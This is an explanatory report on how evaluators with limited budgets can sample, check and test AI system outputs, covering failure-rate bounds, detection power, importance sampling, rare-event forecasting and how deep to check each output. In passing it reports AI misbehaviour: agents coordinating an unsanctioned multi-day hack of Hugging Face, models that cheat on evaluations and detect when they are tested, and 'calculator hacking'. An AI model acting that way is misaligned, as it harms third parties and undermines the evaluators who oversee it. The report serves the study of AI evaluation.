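# How much to audit or test AI system outputs on a limited budget

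## What an evaluator has to decide

An evaluator examines a sample of an AI system's outputs, usually a small one, and judges from it how well, or how safely, the whole system works. A chatbot can answer millions of questions in the time a person needs to read a few hundred of the answers, and its developer may replace it before the person finishes. Companies that build AI systems face this problem, as do the businesses that buy them, the government institutes that examine them and a small number of independent testing organisations. Much of the theory is old, because factory inspectors and accountants have long worked from samples. A less familiar difficulty is that an AI system may change several times a year, and a finding about one version may not hold for the next.

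### The basic terms

In a *check*, a person or program examines one output and gives a verdict of acceptable or failed. An *expert check* is an expensive check whose verdict the evaluator treats as correct. A *cheap judge* is an automated or low-cost checker, often a language model, that sometimes gives the wrong verdict.

The *failure rate* is the share of outputs, over a stated population of uses, that a perfect check would mark as failed. It depends heavily on the population. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for an agent (an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps) built on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The agent had to repair faults in Django, a web framework. Among the tasks whose descriptions contained no error trace, it failed on 9 of the 59 shortest (15.3%) and on 7 of the 14 longest (50%). Both are correct failure rates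 for the same agent, so a failure rate is hard to interpret without a description of the tasks.

*Detection power* is the probability that a check flags an output that is in fact a failure. Suppose that 5% of outputs fail and that a check has a detection power of 80%. Among 1,000 outputs there are about 50 failures. The check flags 40 of them and passes 10, and an evaluator who simply counts flags will put the failure rate at 4%. (That assumes the check never flags good work. Real checks do.)

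A *version* is a release of a model or system that replaces an earlier one. It may use the same model, since changing the instructions, tools or surrounding software can also alter an agent's behaviour. The *budget* is whatever runs out first: money, expert hours, computing time or days before the release.

An *audit* means checking a sample of outputs that a system has already produced in use. A *test* means giving a system inputs that the evaluator has chosen and checking the outputs, usually before release. In September 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, published a summary of its test of Claude Opus 5.5, which it carried out before Anthropic released the model. A month earlier, METR had done something closer to an audit. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) deals with an incident in which OpenAI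 agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators had to reconstruct what the agents had already done. They examined this material because something had gone wrong, so it can't be used to estimate how often such incidents happen.

Some writers use "audit" much more broadly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean outsiders verifying a developer's safety and security claims with access to confidential information, which can include staff interviews and governance records. The narrow sense is enough for deciding how many outputs to check.

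Tests and audits have opposite weaknesses. A test lets the evaluator create rare or dangerous situations before the system is released to the public, but the chosen inputs may not resemble real use, and the system may behave differently when tested. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), former METR researcher Lawrence Chan describes models that cheat more on evaluations and learn to tell when they are being evaluated. An audit covers real use but comes too late to prevent the failures it finds.

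### Three reasons to check

Some evaluators want to estimate the failure rate, perhaps to decide whether a system is good enough to release. They need a sample that resembles the population, and the number of checks depends on how precise the estimate has to be. Others want to find failures so that someone can fix them. They gain nothing from checking an acceptable output, and almost nothing from finding a tenth example of a fault the engineers already know about.

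The remaining aim is to deter bad work by the party being evaluated, which may be a contractor, a company or an AI system that behaves differently when watched. This aim covers the outputs nobody checks as well, because the party has to do all its work without knowing which pieces the evaluator will pick. The number of checks needed depends on how the party reacts. A few unpredictable checks with serious consequences might be enough, while thousands on a published schedule might achieve very little. The party may also try to mislead the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues want the most demanding audits to rule out serious deception by the company being audited, but they concede that nobody can do this yet.

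The first two aims conflict in an experiment by Asgari and colleagues. They took the published results of 13 agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software faults for an agent to repair, and asked what an evaluator would have learned by running only 100 of the tasks. They compared several ways of picking the 100, including random choice. Another method, Category Partition, groups the tasks by features such as the software project, the length of the description and the presence of an error trace, then takes one task from each group in turn. A third has a language model rate every task in advance on several kinds of difficulty, such as how hard the fault is to locate, and takes the hardest first. The figures are medians over the 13 agents.

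| Way of choosing 100 tasks | Failures found | Error in the estimated success rate | Cost of running the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 27.4 | 3.3 percentage points | $45 |
| Spread across categories | 29.0 | 1.8 percentage points | $47 |
| Hardest first | 53.0 | 25.8 percentage points | $80 |
| (All 500 tasks) | | | $225 |

The median agent failed on about 27% of the full set. An evaluator who ran only the hardest tasks and reported the result as the overall failure rate would have said 53%, almost double the true rate. A random sample would have given about the right rate, but found half as many failures for the engineers to work on. On all ten benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) in the study, choosing the hardest tasks first found more failures than choosing at random.

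The advantage of checking the hardest tasks first depends on what the evaluator is paying for. Hard tasks take longer to run, so hardest-first found only about 66 failures per $100 of running costs, compared with about 61 for random choice. SWE-bench Verified grades results automatically, so running the agent is nearly the whole expense. If a person had to read each result for $50, the 100 checks would cost about $5,000 under either method, and each failure found would cost roughly $184 with random choice and $96 with hardest-first.

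### Why budgets run short

Some evaluations of the most advanced models now use hundreds of millions of tokens, according to *Optimal stopping*, an August 2026 post by Britain's AI Security Institute. Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write, and developers charge by the token. The institute has released a tool for ending runs once more of them would add little. It had earlier found that capping an evaluation at a fixed budget can underestimate what agents can do, especially with newer models.

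Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, cost about $40,000 for 21,730 runs covering nine models and nine benchmarks. That is less than $2 a run, but it covers only one attempt at each task. Eight attempts, which would give some idea of how reliable the agents are, would cost roughly $320,000. Testing one agent on GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks, cost up to $2,829.

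Grading an AI system's output can cost as much as producing it. In PaperBench, an agent has to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Running the agent cost about $8,000, and grading its work with a small language model added $1,320. Grading with a stronger model would have cost about $830 a paper, or $16,600 in all, about twice the cost of the runs.

Several of these figures are based on models and prices from 2024 and 2025, but more recent figures are not obviously smaller. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts one pass of one agent through SWE-bench Verified at several hundred dollars for leading models, and one pass through SWE-bench Multimodal at over $2,200 for the most expensive of them. A team developing an agent may need dozens of passes.

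Checking a system's outputs while it is in use is also expensive, even with no human involved. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) repeats an estimate that evaluation can easily take 10% to 15% of what an organisation spends on running language models. OpenAI said the new safety monitoring it introduced in August 2026 added about 20% to computing costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*).

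Evaluators can be short of time, model access and test materials as well as money. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days with a model before its release, where they used to get weeks. They often share one connection to the model with other testers and soon hit its usage limits. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, was asked for a harder version of a cybersecurity benchmark, in which models must find and exploit serious unpublished software flaws. Canal would have to buy knowledge of such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, on a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. Chan attributes much of the pressure on testers to developers giving access voluntarily, which means testers "have to stay on their good side".

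There are also few people to do the work. Two METR staff members and one contractor carried out the Hugging Face investigation. In *The situation we are in*, Haggstrom quotes a METR insider who calls the organisation and others like it "woefully under-resourced" and unable to keep up with the evaluations that companies and governments request. Demand is rising. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are both expanding their work with outside evaluators. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer adjusts the model or people start to use it differently. They propose that conclusions lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them stop holding, which is sensible but would create more work.

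### A case with 2,000 checks

For example, an evaluator might have $100,000 a year, enough for 2,000 expert checks at $50 each. The developer releases four versions that year, and the evaluator believes from past experience that the failure rate is about 5%.

The $50 is an assumption, since public prices for expert review are hard to find. It is plausible, though, because METR assumed $150 an hour for skilled human work when it compared the costs of people and AI agents, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. At that rate, $50 buys 20 minutes, which is enough to read a reply to a customer or a short piece of code. It is far too little to judge an attempt at reproducing a research paper, where even PaperBench's cheaper automated judge costs $66 each time. The whole year's budget would buy one or two of the unpublished software flaws.

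An even split gives each version 500 checks, which should turn up about 25 failures if the experts miss nothing. If each version handles a million requests, it fails about 50,000 times, and the evaluator sees only 25 of those failures. That sample is too small for repairing the system one failure at a time. The 25 are useful if they reveal kinds of failure, or if the evaluator only wants the failure rate.

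The evaluator has four things to settle, and the even split settles only one of them, rather thoughtlessly.

An evaluator has to decide how many checks the question needs. Five hundred may be far more than it takes to show that a version is terrible, but far too few to show that a rare and dangerous failure never happens.

The evaluator also has to decide how deep each check should go. The same money buys 2,000 checks of 20 minutes or about 667 checks of an hour. The longer check is probably more likely to catch a problem, but it leaves unread two-thirds of the outputs that the shorter checks would cover. In a test, depth can also mean repetition. Five hundred runs could cover 500 tasks once each, or 62 tasks about eight times each. Repetition can greatly change the result. Hugging Face cites performance on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, that fell from 60% on a single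 run to 25% when the measure was consistency over eight runs.

The evaluator has to decide how to divide the checks among versions of the system. If the second version is the first with small changes, much of what the evaluator learned from the first 500 checks still applies, and some of the second 500 could be saved for a version that differs more. If the developer has rebuilt the system, the old results may be of very little use. The evaluator often has to use some checks to find out which is the case.

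An evaluator also has to decide when to stop checking. If the first 200 checks on a new version turn up 40 failures, the failure rate is clearly well above 5%, and the other 300 checks would probably be more useful after the developer has made repairs. If the first 200 turn up none, stopping is riskier, because an evaluator who looks at the results after every batch and stops when they look good will sometimes approve a bad version by luck. It is safer to write down the stopping rule before the first check.

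## What a given number of checks can show

Suppose the evaluator uses 500 checks on the first version and the experts find nothing wrong. The version may be nearly perfect, or it may fail fairly often and the evaluator may have been lucky. The evaluator can use simple arithmetic to calculate how lucky.

### A clean result

If outputs fail independently at a rate p, and the experts miss nothing, one check passes with probability 1 − p and n checks all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. A version that fails 1% of the time would get through 500 checks only 0.7% of the time. A version that fails once in 1,000 outputs would get through 61% of the time. By convention, evaluators reject any failure rate that would have given them a clean result less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives the highest rate they can't reject, the *95% upper limit*:

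p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 500 checks the limit is 0.6%. A good shortcut is 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

It is easy to read too much into this limit. It doesn't mean that the failure rate is 0.6%, or that there is a 95% chance of the rate being lower, since that chance also depends on what the evaluator knew beforehand. (An evaluator who expected a rate of 5% should have seen about 25 failures. After seeing none, it might be wise to check the experts before congratulating the developer.)

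A limit of 0.6% could also allow a lot of harm, since it means up to 6,000 expected failures over a million requests. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies the failure rate by the number of requests, and shows that models with similar benchmark scores can differ by an order of magnitude in expected failures.

The chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the failure rate and n is the number of outputs checked. If one output in 1,000 fails, 500 checks have a 39% chance of finding at least one failure. Using the whole year's 2,000 checks on one version raises the chance to 86%. Reaching 95% would take about 3,000 checks and cost $150,000, which is more than the evaluator has.

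Five hundred checks are more useful for measuring common failures. If 25 of the 500 outputs fail, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3.3% to 7.3%. That shows the version's failure rate is well above 1%, but it isn't precise enough to tell 5% from 6%.

### Checks that miss failures

Experts miss some failures. If a check has detection power d, meaning it catches a fraction d of failures, and the true failure rate is p, the evaluator sees failures at a rate of d × p. The evaluator therefore has to divide the upper limit on the failure rate by d, and is less likely to see a rare failure.

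| Detection power | Upper limit after 500 clean checks | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 failure in 500 checks | The same in 2,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.60% | 39% | 86% |
| 80% | 0.75% | 33% | 80% |
| 50% | 1.2% | 22% | 63% |

The table is optimistic because it assumes that misses happen at random. An expert who doesn't recognise a certain kind of failure will probably miss it every time, so their chance of detecting it stays close to zero however many outputs they check. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) points out that an observed label may be wrong about whether a system failed, even for systems much simpler than a language model.

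OpenAI's researchers divide the problem in the same way in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). They took real conversations with an earlier model and had a new model write the next reply. They write that catching a misbehaviour this way depends on simulating enough conversations and on having an audit sensitive enough to notice it. They committed in advance to a threshold of about 0.003% for new kinds of misbehaviour. By the 3/n rule, setting an upper limit that low takes about 100,000 clean conversations if the audit catches every case, or 200,000 if it catches half. At $50 each, 100,000 expert checks would cost $5 million, so work on this scale needs automated graders.

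Even a very large sample can mislead if it differs from real use. Williams and colleagues predicted that a misbehaviour they call calculator hacking would occur in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4. After release, the rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times the prediction. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

### Checks that resemble one another

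The formulas above also assume that each check brings fresh information. Ten replies from one conversation share a user, a topic and often a misunderstanding, so if one is bad the others are more likely to be bad too. The *effective sample size* is the number of independent checks that would give the same precision:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of checks, m is the number in each group, and ρ is the correlation between the verdicts on two outputs from the same group. If the evaluator checks 500 outputs, 10 from each of 50 conversations, and ρ is 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 500 checks give about as much information as 179 independent ones.

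As a rough approximation, using 179 instead of 500 in the earlier formulas raises the upper limit on the failure rate after a clean result from 0.6% to 1.7%, and lowers the chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 failure from 39% to about 16%. The 500 checks would count in full if ρ were 0, but as only 50, one for each conversation, if ρ were 1.

A sample with no failures gives no evidence about whether failures come in clusters, so the evaluator has to use a value of ρ from earlier versions or similar systems. Taking one output from each of 500 conversations avoids the problem, but it may cost more if the expert has to read the earlier turns to understand the reply.

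### Why better systems are harder to audit

The precision of an estimated failure rate depends mainly on how many failures the evaluator sees. Getting the standard error down to a tenth of the failure rate takes about 100 failures, which requires about 2,000 checks if 5% of outputs fail and 20,000 if 0.5% do. For a failure that occurs once in 100,000 outputs, *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of 10 million checks.

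Improvements also become harder to confirm as the failure rate falls. An evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 5% to 2.5% at the usual 5% significance level needs about 900 checks of each version. Each further halving takes roughly twice as many checks to confirm as the one before.

*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) presents a related difficulty as a mathematical law. Wang is an independent researcher, and there seems to have been no scholarly reply to the paper since it came out in April 2026. Most of its theorems concern calibration, meaning whether a system's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated system is right on 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. It can still be wrong often, as long as its stated confidence is low enough to match its accuracy.

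Wang considers a system that is wrong on a share ε of its answers and always states a confidence of about 1 − ε. Any method needs about ε/δ² checks to distinguish perfect calibration from a gap of size δ between the system's confidence and its accuracy. Wang then assumes that the gap worth finding is about as large as the error rate. Setting δ equal to ε gives about 1/ε checks, so no method can reliably detect the gap unless the number of checks times the error rate reaches about 1.

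A similar result for failure rates follows from basic probability. When the number of checks multiplied by the failure rate is 1, the evaluator has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure. When the product is 3, the chance is about 95%. For a 1-in-1,000 failure, the 500 checks give a product of only 0.5, which means about a 39% chance.

Measuring miscalibration is harder than detecting it, because the gap between confidence and accuracy may vary with the level of confidence, so the evaluator has to spread the checks over all the levels. Wang assumes that the gap changes by at most L times the change in confidence, and shows that in the worst case this allows, the measurement error is at least about (Lε/n)^(1/3), where n is the number of checks. Halving this bound takes eight times as many checks. Wang's appendix shows that the error shrinks much faster, in proportion to 1/√n, if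 the miscalibration follows a simple pattern with one unknown number.

Some of the paper's claims about benchmarks don't hold up as claims about accuracy. Wang reports that typical improvements on 7 of 11 well-known benchmarks fall below the floor. For SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software faults, the paper gives a floor of 11.2 percentage points and typical improvements of 5 to 15. But that floor is for calibration, and the improvements appear to be in the share of faults repaired. Wang's formula for accuracy, 2√(ε(1 − ε)/n), gives a floor of about 4.1 points, which is below the whole range of improvements. The same mismatch affects the claim that 77% of comparisons between three models on the separate subjects of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, are noise.

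Wang does use the accuracy formula in another count, which covers 64 comparisons of published scores, mostly for older models such as GPT-4. Of these, 23% were too close to call or marginal. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, none of the three pairs was clearly distinguishable. The formula is only a rough guide here because it gives the margin of error for one score, not for the difference between two. Still, the results support the modest conclusion that small benchmarks can't separate models with similar scores.

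Wang also proves a worst-case bound for evaluators who have no correct answers to compare with, including those who use another model as a judge. The same outputs could be paired with different sets of right answers, and a method that uses only the outputs can't distinguish between these cases. Its estimate of the calibration error, on a scale from 0 to 1, could therefore be off by 0.5. This means the method can't guarantee an accurate estimate, but a model judge can still be useful in practice because its judgments may contain a good deal of information about the right answers.

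The paper gives a better result for evaluators who choose what to check. They can use half the checks to find out whether the system is overconfident or underconfident at each confidence level, and the other half to measure the gaps whose direction is now clear. The floor then falls to about √(ε/n) and no longer depends on L. With 500 checks, an error rate of 5% and L = 1, it falls from about 4.6 percentage points to 1, ignoring constant factors. In Wang's experiment on MMLU, 2,000 chosen checks gave errors of 0.8 to 0.9 points for all three models.

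Choosing which outputs to check also helps with small groups of users. If a group makes 5% of the requests, a random sample of 500 contains about 25 of them. Finding no failures among those 25 would only show that the group's failure rate is below about 11%.

### Looking where failures are likely

In the experiment by Asgari and colleagues, running the hardest tasks first found more failures but ruined the estimate of the success rate. *Importance sampling* avoids this problem. The evaluator over-samples inputs that are likely to fail, then weights the results to correct for the over-sampling. If an input appears in the sample 100 times as often as in real use, each failure on it counts as one hundredth of a failure.

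Kim and colleagues applied this to school mathematics problems, making about 100,000 variants of each by changing names and numbers. Failures clustered heavily. On one problem, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came from variants containing the fraction 2/7. The researchers began with random variants, then repeatedly shifted the sampling towards values that had produced failures. In the best case they needed 156 times fewer runs than random sampling for the same precision, though in one of the weaker cases the saving was less than fourfold.

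The paper left out some combinations of model and problem because the failures were too rare to measure. This is an important limit of the method, which needs a few failures to learn from. It also needs a known probability for each input, which is easy to get for a mathematics template but hard to get for real customers' requests.

A model can also fail on one attempt at an input and succeed on the next. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. It complied with 1.6% of them when it answered each once, and complied at least once with 74% when it answered each 10,000 times. The researchers could estimate such small probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples by altering the model's internal activity to make it less safe, sampling from the altered model and reweighting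 the results. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. An outside evaluator without access to the model's internals couldn't use this method.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that requires only the ability to send prompts. An evaluator might keep the worst tenth of the responses, generate new prompts close to the ones that caused them, and repeat. After three rounds, the remaining behaviour has a probability of about 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. The method worked with as few as 200 evaluations. It requires a behaviour that comes in degrees, such as excessively long answers, and it uses artificial prompts. Eshra and colleagues warn that the probabilities are reference measures for comparing models, not rates to expect in use.

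### Forecasting from near misses

An evaluator who has seen no failures may still have seen near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use near misses to forecast failures in a much larger deployment. For each test query, they estimate the probability q that the model shows the unwanted behaviour. Of two queries that have never produced a dangerous answer, one might have a q of 1 in 1,000 and the other a q of 1 in a billion. They convert each q to a score, −log(−log q), and take the ten highest scores. They plot each of these scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher, fit a straight line to the ten points, and extend it to the size of the deployment.

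The method used 900 test queries to forecast how dangerous the worst of 90,000 queries would be. For misuse, such as requests for help with chemical weapons, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sample and deployment sizes, the figure was 72%. The average error in those tests was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very wrong. About a third were too low, which is the more dangerous error because it understates the risk.

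The method assumes that the straight line continues beyond the test data, and that the test queries come from the same population as the queries in actual use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) reports a case where the method failed badly, using real user prompts that had been marked as toxic. Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried.

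Schwarzer and Niekum's explanation involves the same problem as the clean sample. If a rare kind of prompt is much more dangerous than the rest, a small test set will probably contain none of it. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts, but the deployment is large enough to include the dangerous ones too. They propose training the model so that its risks follow the line more closely, which cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. That may help a developer, but an outside evaluator can't retrain the model.

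### When no affordable sample is large enough

Suppose a failure occurs once in a million outputs and costs $5 million each time. With four versions a year and a million requests to each, the expected loss is $20 million a year. The evaluator's 2,000 checks have a 0.2% chance of finding even one example. A clean result is almost as likely if the failure exists (99.8%) as if it doesn't (100%), so it is very weak evidence that the failure doesn't exist. A 95% chance of finding the failure would take 3 million checks, which would cost $150 million.

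*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* lists "non-test assurance evidence" among the ways of dealing with rare events, alongside statistical bounds and cautious assumptions. Such evidence might come from an AI system's design. For example, if ordinary software outside the model's control blocks every payment above $1,000, an evaluator can inspect that software instead of waiting for the model to attempt a ruinous payment.

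Testers can also search for the failure directly, by writing hostile prompts or by training the model to misbehave. Finding an example proves that the failure can happen, but doesn't show how often. A search that finds none is weaker evidence because, as Jones and colleagues point out, testers may have looked in the wrong place. Schwarzer and Niekum note that deliberately causing severe failures may be dangerous, even during an evaluation.

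When their assumptions hold, rare-event methods can help estimate the probability of outputs too rare for random sampling to find. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared two such methods on small models. Importance sampling beat extrapolation from the model's internal activity, and both beat ordinary sampling. But Wu and Hilton argue that stronger guarantees about worst-case behaviour will require new methods.

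Evaluators can also test the safeguards by planting failures, so they don't have to wait for a rare event. Suppose a filter stands between the model and the public. The evaluator checks 1,500 of the model's outputs and finds no failures, which gives an upper limit of 0.2% on the failure rate. The evaluator then plants 500 examples of the dangerous failure, and the filter stops them all, so it probably misses fewer than 0.6%. Multiplying the two limits gives a limit of 0.0012%, or about 1 in 83,000, on the rate of failures that reach the public, with roughly 90% confidence that both limits hold. If the evaluator had instead used all 2,000 checks on outputs and found no failures, the limit would have been only about 1 in 670.

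The multiplication is valid only if the filter stops real failures as reliably as planted ones, and a failure strange enough to surprise the developer may also get past the filter. Even if the multiplication is valid, the limit is still about 12 times the actual rate of one in a million, and it allows an expected loss of about $240 million a year. The evaluator would have to ask for another safeguard or a change that makes the failure less expensive.

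## Checking each output thoroughly or checking more outputs

So far, the evaluator has checked each output once. An evaluator with 500 checks for a version could instead check 100 outputs five times each. *Breadth* is the number of different tasks or outputs the evaluator examines, and *depth* is the effort put into each one. On a fixed budget, increasing depth usually reduces breadth.

"Depth" can mean checking one output several times, perhaps with different people or under different conditions. It can also mean running the same task again and checking the new output, or letting the system work longer on each attempt, which uses more computing power. These methods correct different errors, so evidence for one isn't evidence for the others.

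### Several checks on one output

Suppose a check catches half of all failures, and repeat checks of the same output are independent, so three together catch 87.5%. If 5% of outputs fail and producing outputs uses none of the budget, an evaluator with 500 checks will find 12 or 13 failures by checking 500 outputs once each, but only about 7 by checking 167 outputs three times each.

If producing each output costs as much as five checks, the same budget covers 83 outputs checked once or 62 checked three times. Checking once now finds 2.1 failures on average, and checking three times finds 2.7. It therefore makes sense to check each output more thoroughly when outputs are expensive to produce.

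*DEPTHBENCHCAD* (Yang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to estimating a failure rate. In its computer-aided design (CAD) tasks, an AI system writes a program that draws a mechanical part, such as a pulley. An engineer may later change the program's numbers to widen a hole or add a rib, and this can break a program that drew the original part correctly. Each check makes one such edit, reruns the program and tests the resulting shape automatically.

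The estimate can be wrong because the tasks happened to be easy, because the system happened to write good programs for them, or because the edits happened to be gentle. The formula has a term for each:

variance of the estimate = T/q + G/(qg) + (E/(qg)) × (1/k − 1/M)

Here q is the number of tasks, g is the number of programs the system generates for each task, and k is the number of edits the evaluator checks on each program, out of M possible edits. T is the variance between tasks, G is the variance between programs for the same task, and E is the variance between edits of the same program. Checking every edit (k = M) makes the last term zero, because no uncertainty about those programs remains. It doesn't change the other two terms, and only adding tasks can reduce the first.

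The best depth depends on costs as well. With one program per task, each task has a fixed cost F, for preparing it and generating the program, plus a cost c for every check. A budget B therefore covers B/(F + ck) tasks. Substituting that for q gives

variance = (F + ck)(R + E/k)/B

where R = T + G − E/M is the remaining variance, the part that extra checks on the same program can't reduce. Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that don't involve k, one that grows with depth (cRk) and one that shrinks (FE/k). The total is smallest when the growing and shrinking terms are equal, which happens at

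k = √[(E × F) / (R × c)]

For example, suppose the variances are 0.04 between tasks, 0.02 between generations and 0.10 within outputs, and there are so many possible edits that E/M is negligible. (The variances add up to 0.16, the variance of a pass-or-fail verdict with a 20% failure rate.) With a fixed cost of 5 and a check cost of 1, the best depth is √(0.10 × 5/0.06), or about 3. With a fixed cost of 34, it is 7 or 8. The table shows what a budget of 500 would buy.

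| Checks per program | Tasks, fixed cost 5 | Standard error | Tasks, fixed cost 34 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83 | 4.4 points | 14 | 10.7 points |
| 3 | 62 | 3.9 points | 13 | 8.5 points |
| 7 | 41 | 4.3 points | 12 | 7.9 points |
| 16 | 23 | 5.4 points | 10 | 8.1 points |

The error changes little near the best number of checks per output, so a rough guess at the variances is usually good enough. The serious mistakes are checking expensive outputs only once and cheap ones sixteen times.

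### The CAD experiment

Yang and colleagues tried this on five systems and two sets of tasks, called environments. One had 72 tasks, with parts such as brackets and pulleys, and the other had 48, with parts such as hinges and bottle caps. Every task had 16 possible edits. The researchers ran all 16 on every program, about 44,000 checks in total, then calculated how far off an evaluator would typically have been with a budget of 1,024 units, where each check uses one unit. They report a scaled error, the mean squared error multiplied by the budget.

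In the first environment, going from 4 checks per program to 16 raised the scaled error by 69% for GPT-4.1 mini and cut it by 58% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In more familiar units, the typical error rose from 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points for GPT-4.1 mini and fell from 3.5 to 2.3 for Gemini. (The deeper design for GPT-4.1 mini also left 112 units of the budget unspent, because it had already used all 48 tasks set aside for testing, so the comparison is a little unfair to depth.)

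The formula explains the difference well. A program from GPT-4.1 mini cost the same as one check, so deeper checking cut the number of programs the budget could cover from 184 to 48. A program from Gemini cost as much as 16 checks. Gemini's programs were also more likely to survive some edits and break under others. The published errors imply a within-program variance of about 0.23 for Gemini, compared with 0.08 for GPT-4.1 mini.

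An evaluator has to know these variances before choosing a depth. The researchers estimated them from a separate group of tasks, a step they call calibration, and predicted whether going from 4 to 8 checks, and from 8 to 16, would help each system. Their predictions were right in 19 of 20 comparisons. The one wrong prediction was for GPT-5.5, where the two depths were almost equally good.

Full calibration in the first environment used between 2 and 5.7 times the budget of the evaluation it was meant to improve. The tuned designs there had average scaled errors between 0.481 and 0.533, slightly worse than the 0.471 from the best fixed depth, which was 16 checks for every system. In the second environment, two tuned designs beat the best fixed depth by about 6% and 10%, before counting the budget used for calibration. A smaller calibration used 28% to 77% of the evaluation budget in the first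 environment. A 10% saving would take roughly three to eight evaluations to make up for that, and by then the developer may have replaced the system.

Comparing calibration with the best fixed depth slightly understates its value, since nobody knows that depth in advance. The best depth was 16 in one environment and 10 in the other. But using 16 in both would have raised the error in the second by only 7%, so an evaluator who picks a sensible depth without calibrating loses very little accuracy.

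For some systems, the automatic checker's mistakes caused more error than sampling did. Two experts reviewed 800 of its verdicts and found that it had missed about 8% of the failures by Claude Sonnet 4.6. This made the model's measured failure rate 3.65 points too low, an error that more checks by the same checker wouldn't fix. The typical sampling error at 16 checks per program was 2.9 points.

### Several people judging one output

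When the checks are human opinions, the evidence on depth seems to conflict. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that collecting one rating for each document gave more stable rankings than collecting two ratings for each of half as many documents. The formula predicts this if a new document costs nothing extra, because F is then zero and the best depth is one rating per document.

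*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reached the opposite conclusion using simulations based on seven datasets. With the total number of ratings fixed, collecting as many as 100 per item could make a comparison between two models more reproducible. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the best number of ratings per item can rise when the simulation accounts for individual raters' habits, for example from 9 to 20 on a dataset about toxic language.

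The studies' results probably differ because they measure different things. If an evaluator wants to know how closely a model matches public opinion on each item, one person's rating is a poor guide, and adding more items doesn't improve it. An evaluator who only wants to know what share of outputs fail, and trusts the expert's verdict, is closer to the case in the first study and should usually prefer checking more outputs.

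### Running the same task again

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an evaluator gains by running each task several times and averaging the results. Sixteen models each attempted 99 recent programming problems, with two versions of the prompt and five runs of each.

Repeating runs helped only a little. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so repeating those problems added almost no information. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. For the median model, an evaluator could get the same 14% by running about a third more problems once each.

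Zhou and colleagues account for the cost of new problems with the same kind of square-root rule, applied to the number of runs per problem. On their data, repeating runs is worthwhile when a new problem costs more than about 3.5 runs, and five runs per problem are best when it costs about 88. They recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem, mainly to measure how much the results vary. They also warn against counting five runs of 99 problems as 495 independent results. Doing so made the interval for performance on new problems about half as wide as it should have been.

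Their models ran at a fairly low randomness setting, and repetition would help more on a benchmark with more problems of middling difficulty. Still, a similar pattern appears in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), which tested small coding agents. Over eight runs of 128 tasks, the baseline agent never solved 83, always solved 10, and had mixed results on only 35. It would be sensible to save repetitions for tasks like those 35, which is the aim of the stopping tool from the AI Security Institute (AISI).

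Repetition is much more valuable for comparing two models on the same questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025, a different Wang from the one who wrote *The Verification Tax*) explains why. Similar models tend to do worse on the same questions, so subtracting one model's result from the other's on each question removes much of the effect of question difficulty. Most of the remaining variation usually comes from the randomness of individual runs, which averaging reduces.

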